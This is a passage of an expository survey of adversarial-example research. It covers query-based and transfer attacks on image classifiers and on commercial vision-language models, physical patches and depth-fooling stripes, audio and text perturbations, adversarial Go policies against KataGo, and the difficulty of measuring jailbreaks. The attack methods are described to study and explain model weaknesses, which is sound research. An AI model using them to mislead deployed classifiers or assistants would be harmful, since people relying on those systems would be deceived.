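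The Boundary Attack learns little from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used them to estimate a gradient. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker adds many small random perturbations hu and records s(u) = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct:

direction ≈ average of u · s(u)

This method estimates the direction as score-based attacks do, but uses only the sign of each slope. The estimate works only very close to the boundary, because farther away all the queried images get the same label. The attacker therefore starts each round with a binary search between the current image and the original to find the boundary. The attacker then estimates the direction from 100 or more queries and steps that way into the region of wrong labels.

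With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within 8/255 for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images tested. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 1,000 queries would have taken about half a minute and 1.2 million about eleven hours. A long series of nearly identical images may also alert a service's operator to the attack.

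After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, targeted attacks still had a median L2 perturbation length of 10.95, compared with 0.84 for untargeted attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the starting point, since a search that begins at an arbitrary picture of the target class can get stuck far from the original image. Later work has reduced the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions by trying both at the same distance, without locating the boundary along either. If only one produces a wrong label, that direction is better.

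### Training a substitute

Both kinds of attack have to query the target again for every new image. An attacker can avoid this by using one set of queries to train an imitation of the target, then running white-box attacks on the imitation. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this without a large collection of labelled data.

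The attacker gathers a small set of suitable inputs, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute network on the answers. To choose further inputs, the attacker computes how the substitute's score for each label changes with the input, and takes a step in that direction:

new input = x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's score for the label of x)

In each round, the target labels the new inputs and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. The set doubles each round, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. The new inputs lie where the substitute's output changes fastest, which helps the substitute copy the target's decision boundaries. Substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

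Papernot and colleagues first uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them without revealing its architecture or weights. This network reached an accuracy of 94.97%. A substitute that began with 150 other MNIST digits reached only 81.20%, but when the researchers applied FGSM to it with ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. When the substitute began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72%. They then had Amazon and Google train models on the same kind of data, and used logistic regression as the substitute. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

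The models attacked on these commercial services were not the companies' own products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service learned from data supplied by the user, whereas Google's ready-made image-recognition service had learned from large amounts of the company's own data. The task was also easy to imitate, because digits vary little, a budget of 0.3 is large, and Amazon's model turned out to be a form of logistic regression itself. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had yet shown the method to work on more complex images, such as those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

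The substitute need not be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. An attacker can therefore use the substitute's gradients to attack a target that has none, such as a decision tree.

### What makes an attack transfer

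An attacker who cannot query the target has to compute perturbations on a network that somebody else has trained, called a surrogate. A perturbation computed on a single surrogate partly exploits errors peculiar to that network, which do not help against the target. Most methods for improving transfer try to avoid exploiting such errors.

The simplest way to make an attack transfer better to an unseen network is to attack several surrogate networks at once by maximising their combined loss, which favours errors they share. Brendel and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Liu and colleagues in which attacks on groups of networks succeeded up to 100% of the time in certain settings. Attackers also crop, shift or resize the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions. A third method averages the gradient over successive steps or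 several noisy copies of the image, which tends to cancel fluctuations specific to one point on one network.

Adversarial examples also transfer better when the surrogate resembles the target. In one of Papernot and colleagues' tests on digits, with ε = 0.4, a surrogate with the target's own architecture had a transfer rate of 76%. Surrogates with eight other architectures had rates between 43% and 66%, and removing the convolutional layers caused the biggest drop. Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited, which seems to understate it for this test, though the differences shrank at larger ε. The surrogate's accuracy mattered less. On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71%.

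Targeted attacks transfer less often, because they work only if the surrogate and the target have the same wrong class in the same direction.

### Transfer to vision-language models

Vision-language models, also called multimodal large language models (MLLMs), take an image and a written question, and answer in words. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested in May 2026 whether the old transfer methods work against commercial models of this kind. They used no new technique because they wanted to find out how little an attacker needs.

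Zhang and colleagues used as surrogates several publicly available CLIP models, which are networks trained to match pictures with captions. A CLIP model turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and pictures and texts with similar content get similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues used projected gradient descent to alter a picture so that its embedding moved close to that of a different picture or a phrase on all the surrogates at once, with random changes to the image along the way. They usually used a budget of 8/255.

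In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each photograph was genuine. In another, they altered a picture of each of ten celebrities to resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 images, and asked the models who was shown.

| Model | Called a genuine photograph fake | Named the celebrity the attacker chose | Failed to name the right celebrity |
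|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |

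The celebrity test is more informative than the first because it used every pairing of ten people, while the first used only eight photographs and a single phrase. The last column counts every answer that missed the right name, including cases where the model recognised nobody. Hiding what a picture shows is evidently much easier than replacing it with something specific.

Text in the picture made the attack harder. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model they tested still identified the subject correctly or at least did not name the attacker's choice. To make the attack work, they had to alter the whole screenshot, including the text. For a picture of a medicine box, they raised the perturbation budget to 32/255. The box held an acne drug that causes birth defects, and they altered the picture to resemble a prenatal supplement.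 Five of the six models called the product safe in pregnancy every time, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug.

An attentive viewer can sometimes see faint shapes in the perturbations at 8/255, but at 4/255 almost none of the celebrity images produced the chosen name. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these shapes help explain why the attack transfers between models. When they started from random pixels and matched the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a recognisable smoking figure and fragments of the words. This suggests that the attack exploits visual features that many models share.

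Other measurements from 2026 also show that fooling a model is easier than controlling its answer. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) used three CLIP surrogates against Claude 3.5, by then an old model. It changed how the model interpreted the image in 67% of cases but produced the intended content in only 26%. The corresponding rates for an earlier method, M-Attack, were 52% and 7%.

Reported success rates for targeted attacks also depend heavily on how success is defined. Researchers commonly ask the model to describe the altered image and score how similar its answer is to the intended content. With a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on 3.8% of images against GPT-5.4, 4.0% against Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1% against Claude Opus 4.6. The rates were similar for versions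 of these models that reason at length before answering, at 3.3%, 4.6% and 15.0%.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reported a much higher average success rate, 66.7%, across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of images for each. The average similarity was 0.542. If two-thirds of the answers had reached 0.9, the average would have been at least 0.6, so this test must have used a lower threshold. The two sets of results therefore don't show whether newer models are easier to attack. A single image can also work against several companies' models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described the same altered picture of a panda as a dog.

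Some evidence suggests that newer and larger models are better at resisting the same attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that the small models of the GPT-5 series were harder to fool than those of the GPT-4.1 series. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on visible changes that need neither queries nor a surrogate, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture. The attack success rate was about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and about 3 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. But attacks also improve. In the October test, the best earlier method reached its target 25.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, while the new method did so 55.7% of the time.

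## Attacks through objects, sound, text and game moves

The attacks described so far give the network exact pixel values. An attacker who wants to fool a camera in the street can change only an object, and the pixels then depend on the viewpoint, light and lens. This often destroys fine perturbations. If a perturbation makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker, a camera at twice the distance blends them into one pixel, and the perturbation disappears. By 2017, researchers had fooled a classifier with printed images photographed by a phone from almost straight ahead. Others had found that such images stopped working when the angle or distance changed, so real systems seemed fairly safe.

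### Averaging over viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the attack allow for these changes in advance. Let x be the original image or surface pattern, x′ the altered one, and t a transformation that turns either into what the classifier receives, such as a rotation followed by a change of brightness. The attacker chooses a target label y and a distribution T of transformations that might occur. Expectation over transformation (EOT) then solves

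maximise the average, over t drawn from T, of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

P is the probability the network gives to the target label. The function d measures how different the two versions look after the transformation, and the constant λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. This penalty replaces a fixed perturbation budget.

The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so at each step they draw some transformations at random, compute the gradient for each, and move x′ in the average direction. The gradient has to pass back through the transformation. This is easy even for a solid object, because once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of pixels from the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. For objects to be printed, Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

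"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tested 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. Inception v3 gave the randomly chosen target label in 96.4% of these tests. For 200 virtual objects, the rate was 83.4%. The researchers then 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network called the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and gave another wrong answer in 16%. It called the baseball an espresso in 59% and gave another wrong answer in 31%. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

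A perturbation must be larger to keep working under more transformations. The average colour difference per pixel was about a hundred times as large for the virtual objects as for the flat pictures. The experiment tested two printed objects on one network whose weights the attackers had, so it proves that such objects exist but gives little evidence of how a different camera system would respond to them.

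### Patches and stickers

A physical perturbation does not have to be faint. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues printed a small, conspicuous picture that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene. The patch changes a small part of the image without limit, whereas an L∞ attack changes the whole image slightly. The attacker optimises the patch p much as in EOT, but also averages over scenes x and positions l:

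maximise the average, over x, l and t, of log P(y | scene x with the patch t(p) at position l)

The patch works on scenes the attacker has never seen, as a universal perturbation does. In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, a network classifies a banana as a toaster when the patch lies beside it. A classifier that gives each picture a single label has to identify the most prominent thing in it, and the patch's features are more prominent to the network than any real object. One person can compute a patch and post it online for others to print. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), later researchers designed a universal patch against automatic checkouts in shops.

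In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that looked like ordinary vandalism. A road-sign classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign in every photograph taken under laboratory conditions and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Athalye and colleagues remarked that other physical attacks of the time had covered only a few examples on nonstandard classifiers, and this attack fits that description. The classifier also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a complete driving system has to find the sign first and captures it in many frames before it has to act.

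### Stripes that confuse depth estimates

A vehicle with two cameras side by side can estimate distance by finding the same point in both pictures. The horizontal shift between the point's two positions is called the disparity, and it is larger for nearer objects:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity

With a gap of 0.3 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a disparity of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match the two pictures as well as the correct shift of 30, but they correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

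*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026), a September announcement, reports that such patterns mislead several types of sensor, as well as both conventional algorithms and AI models. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, with two universities in Japan, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement gives no distances or success rates. The team was due to present the study in November at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security.

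This error has a different cause from the error with the turtle. Conventional stereo algorithms, which learn nothing from data, also make it, because the striped parts of the two pictures are consistent with several distances. A network can find the right distance only by using other evidence, such as the surroundings of the stripes. Rampazzi also points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the error without an attacker.

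Stripes alone do not always work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), repeating a pattern inside a small patch 7 metres away barely changed the depth estimate, which came out at 7.1 metres. The patch also needed carefully designed gaps. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a vehicle towards two patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres. One patch was assembled from repeated blocks and gaps, and it misled the depth estimate more than the other, which was optimised pixel by pixel. An attacker who understands how stereo depth is measured may therefore do better than one who follows the gradient of a particular network.

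An attack can also cover a whole object or target the camera itself. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a printed surface pattern that makes an object blend into the background in the depth estimate. The pattern caused a full driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The combined depth estimate was wrong even though the other lens had a clear view.

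### Speech

A sound recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech, and an attacker with white-box access can change them as freely as pixels. The output is harder to control than a class label because a speech recogniser returns a whole sentence. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser. DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and, for each frame, outputs a probability for every letter and for a blank. Many sequences of letters and blanks produce the same sentence, and the training loss is lower when their total probability is higher. Carlini and Wagner minimised this loss for a sentence of their choice, together with the size of the perturbation.

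They tried to get each of 100 recordings transcribed as ten different wrong sentences, and succeeded every time. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so its highest peak was about a thirty-fifth as high. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Each frame can produce at most one character, which limits an attacker to 50 characters per second of sound. They also got music transcribed as speech, and speech transcribed as silence.

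Carlini and Wagner's perturbed recordings fooled DeepSpeech only when it received them as files. The attack failed when the sound was played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, for much the same reason that faint pixel changes fail when an image is printed. An attacker can apply EOT here too, with echoes and room noise as the transformations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) lists noise played over the air among the usual attacks on speech recognition.

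### Text

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but cannot change a letter by a small fraction of a letter. To use gradients at all, the attacker needs a numerical form of the text. One way is to give every position a list of numbers, one per possible character, with a 1 for the character that is there and 0 for all the others. Replacing character a with character b at position i then changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the linear approximation predicts

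change in loss ≈ (slope for b at position i) − (slope for a at position i)

HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses this estimate to rank every possible replacement with one backward pass through the network. In one example, a classifier assigned a news item about the centenary of Soweto to world news with 57% probability. After the attack changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, the classifier assigned the item to science and technology with 95% probability.

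The estimate is less reliable than for images, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and the attacker has to replace a whole character. PGD corrects such errors by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one, but there is no text between "mood" and "mooP" at which to recompute it. The attacker therefore has to try the most promising replacements on the network and keep the best. Combinations of replacements soon become too numerous to check, since a text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 6,900 single replacements and more than 23 million pairs.

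Readers also notice changes to text. A typo is usually harmless, but replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and thus its correct label. Attackers therefore often use paraphrases and small edits that a reader would accept as equivalent to the original, though no norm measures that equivalence.

### A superhuman Go program

An attacker in the board game Go has even less freedom, because they can only make legal moves and the opponent replies to each one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then tries out sequences of moves, using the network to judge the resulting positions.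 The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

The true function for the second output is unambiguous because every position has a definite result under perfect play. The error region is the set of positions that KataGo misjudges, and the attacker has to steer a game into one of them.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When an ordinary Go program searches ahead, it assumes that its opponent would move as it would itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, so it could plan to exploit KataGo's mistakes. A program that loses every game learns little, so the adversary first faced early versions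 of KataGo without search. As its win rate rose, Wang and colleagues switched to stronger versions, and then to more search.

The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program.

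Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, this time with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than any human player. More search helped KataGo, but the version without the passing rule still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

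The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting one mistake. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to save the stones. Human players see the danger much earlier.

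People can use the strategy too. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several other strong Go programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. A person can adapt the strategy to a new opponent, so the human results are stronger evidence that these programs share the weakness.

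### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against that program at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

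In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the KataGo developer's own, with more ring positions and more training. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings.

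| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
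| Nine rounds of training | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack without rings exploited a different mistake. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating a position then prevented it from recapturing. The new ring attack on the program with nine rounds of training needed less than 5% of that program's training computation. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, the best result for any of the defences, but the adversary from the last round remained dangerous even at sixteen times as many visits.

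The transformer also failed, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. Lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation, because after nine rounds the program had played many games with rings and reliably beat every earlier adversary, but still lost to slightly different rings. A person who has understood the danger once can handle all these variations about equally easily. The program seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

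### Errors in open-ended language models

A classifier that labels a turtle a rifle is wrong, and a Go position has a definite winner. But a request to a chatbot usually has many acceptable answers, so nobody can write down a single true function for the model to match. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that this makes attacks on language models harder to define, carry out and measure than attacks on classifiers.

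A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. No formal definition of "harmful" exists. To decide whether a jailbreak worked, researchers first searched the model's answers for certain phrases, and now usually use another language model as a judge. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, and attackers can also get the judges to make mistakes. People without specialist knowledge also struggle to judge answers, for example when deciding whether instructions for a bomb would work.

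Attacks that prompt a language model to give harmful answers also have no perturbation budget. With images, a limit on δ ensures that the correct label stays the same, which it would not if the attacker could replace a cat with a dog. Researchers let the attacker write any prompt because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. But then a request to repeat a harmful text would count as an attack, although it reveals no weakness worth knowing about.

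When attackers have no clear objective to optimise, they use a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins with an agreement to help. Rando and colleagues report that even then, searches over text are extremely inefficient and close to random search, and that human experts still find better attacks than automated methods do. The failure of an automated attack is therefore little evidence that a defence would withstand the strongest possible attack.

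Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. This is their response to the claim that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in all circumstances. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem scientifically work on narrow tasks with formal definitions, as image researchers once did by limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255.

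Rando and colleagues' argument is convincing for harmful content in general but weaker for models that act. If an injected instruction makes an assistant send an email that its user did not want, anyone can check whether the email went out, and they accept that success is often measurable in such cases. A meaningful test also does not always need a limit on the input. Tseng and colleagues had no such limit in Go. They instead asked how much computation an attacker needs to defeat the program, and whether the program makes losing mistakes that a human would not. They chose these measures partly because the same measures suit other AI agents. Where the error is clear, a limit on the attacker's computation can replace a limit on the perturbation, though it does not settle what counts as harm.

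### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2022) argues from industry case studies that attackers of machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences from the research literature a low priority. For example, the makers of fraudulent web pages blurred or cropped company logos to get past a commercial detector that examined the pages' appearance. Rando and colleagues likewise report that most attacks that inject instructions into language models use manually written text, which often works.

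The physical experiments do not contradict this, because researchers made the turtle, the stickers and the striped patterns, and the Florida team ran its vehicle tests at a controlled facility. Their results show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often anyone carries them out, and a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more easily remove it.

A person need not compute an attack to use it. Anyone can print a patch that someone else optimised, or project a checkerboard without knowing anything about the network behind the camera. People trying simple tactics may also miss an error that is easy to exploit once known. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring mistake before their adversary found it. Human players could then exploit it without a computer.

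## Why wrong answers lie close to right ones in many dimensions

Random noise rarely reveals an image classifier's errors, just as human players rarely found KataGo's ring mistake. But an attack on the same classifier finds an error close to almost every picture. Both facts follow from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, at least where the boundary between two classes is roughly flat.

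### From noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate how often a network fails on noisy images to the distance of its nearest error. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Suppose that the boundary is a flat surface at distance d from the image and that everything beyond it is an error. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. However many dimensions the space has, that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the probability that this number exceeds d, so

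μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value.

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The noise is much longer. Each of the image's n values adds about σ² to the noise's squared length, so its typical length is σ√n. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, so the noise is typically 388σ long, and a typical noisy copy is about 167 times as far away as the nearest error. In three dimensions, the noise would typically be only 1.7σ long, and the nearest error would be farther away than most noisy copies.

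Reducing the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little. The nearest error is 4.75σ away when the model gets one in a million noisy copies wrong, and 6σ away when it gets one in a billion wrong.

The same arithmetic explains why random testing misses these errors. Random noise as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation spreads over 150,528 directions, so the part that points at the boundary typically covers 1/388 of the distance to it. Noise ten times as long covers about 1/39. For a 32×32 colour image with a flat boundary, noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation would cross the boundary less than once in 60 million tries.

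Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, observed this in trained networks. They trained a network on each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked it along the gradient. They then tested every vulnerable image with 2,000 random perturbations one, two, five or ten times as long as the successful attack. Even the longest mostly failed to change the network's answer, although some made the picture hard for a person to recognise.

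Sutton and colleagues also prove that high accuracy, resistance to noise and vulnerability to attack can occur together. In the simplest version of their model, the points of each class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the classifier cuts the space halfway between the two centres. With 10,000 dimensions and centres 0.1 apart, the balls overlap almost completely, but nearly all the volume of each ball lies very close to any flat cut through its centre, so almost every point is about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. Their bounds then give fewer than two errors per million points. An attacker who can move a point by 0.1 can change the answer for all but about two points in a million, whereas random perturbations of length up to 0.5 do so less than 0.4% of the time. The small gap between the data and the boundary is essential. When Sutton and colleagues let two half-balls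 touch with no gap, random perturbations often caused errors in any number of dimensions.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed, and used the PGD attack to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction. At σ = 0.08, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary, and the attack found an image labelled as a poodle at 0.189. Both distances are far smaller than the length of the noise, which was about 31. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the boundary with one particular class can be much farther away than the nearest error.

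The clearest exception was an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, which could not happen if the boundary were flat. Networks trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 departed less from the formula, but their nearest errors were still farther away than it predicts.

If noise and attacks expose the same errors, training on noisy images should help against both. Ford and colleagues found that such training made networks moderately more robust, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant gain and a large loss of accuracy. The two groups used different networks and noise levels, but by the formula any gain is likely to be small, because the error rate must fall from 1% to one in a million to double the distance to the nearest error. Networks' error rates are far higher than that. After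 training with noise of up to σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, one of Ford and colleagues' networks classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Concentration of measure

Other results need no assumption about the shape of the boundary. They use concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all the volume lies within a short distance of any set that is not tiny. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a typical coordinate of a random point is about 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. If the errors fill a polar cap containing 1% of the surface, the cap extends to within 0.104 of the plane of the equator, and the average point is only about 0.1 away from the cap. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a set grows when one adds everything near it, implies that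 no other set of that size has a greater average distance, and errors scattered in pockets would be closer than those in a cap.

A similar inequality holds for Gaussian noise. If a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the boundary is flat. This holds for any classifier, but it does not guarantee an error near the original image. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance for five networks and found it close to the limit. To move errors farther from the noisy copies, these networks would have to make fewer errors in noise.

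Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a theorem of this kind for an artificial task in which the classifier must tell two concentric spheres apart, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The theorem assumes that the inputs spread evenly over each sphere and that the classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner one. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

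Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

The bound shrinks as the number of dimensions n grows, unless μ shrinks as well. If the classifier makes no errors, the theorem does not apply.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. They used 50 million training points in 500 dimensions, and the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran an attack that moved each point only along its own sphere, so the correct answer stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, although the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

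A second network shows how the errors arise. It squares 500 rotated coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned weight, and compares the total with 1. It is right everywhere if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the weights were in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples. After training on one million points, most of the weights were outside the range, but the network still made no errors in 20 million random tests. At a typical point, the errors from weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the axis of a coordinate whose weight is wrong, where the other weights no longer cancel the error.

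The task is therefore solvable, but not by every reasonable method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for concentric spheres and points out that copying the label of the nearest training example fails. With radii of 1 and 1.3, a random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from another random point on that sphere, but only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere.

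Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The theorem assumes that the images of a class have a probability density no higher than some number U, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. It also assumes that the classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and gives this class's label to at most half of the volume. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

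1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, and by concentration of measure almost all of the cube's volume lies within ε of them. Most of the class's images could be farther away only if they were concentrated in the small remaining volume, which a low maximum density U prevents. If U is 1, at least 99.3% of the class's images are within a distance of 1 of a point with another label, in any number of dimensions. By comparison, two random points in a cube with 150,528 dimensions are about 158 apart.

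Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected the exponent in the published theorem, prove a similar result for targeted attacks. If the classifier gives any label to at least a thousandth of the cube, all but about 4% of the images in the cube, by volume, lie within a distance of 2.5 of an image with that label.

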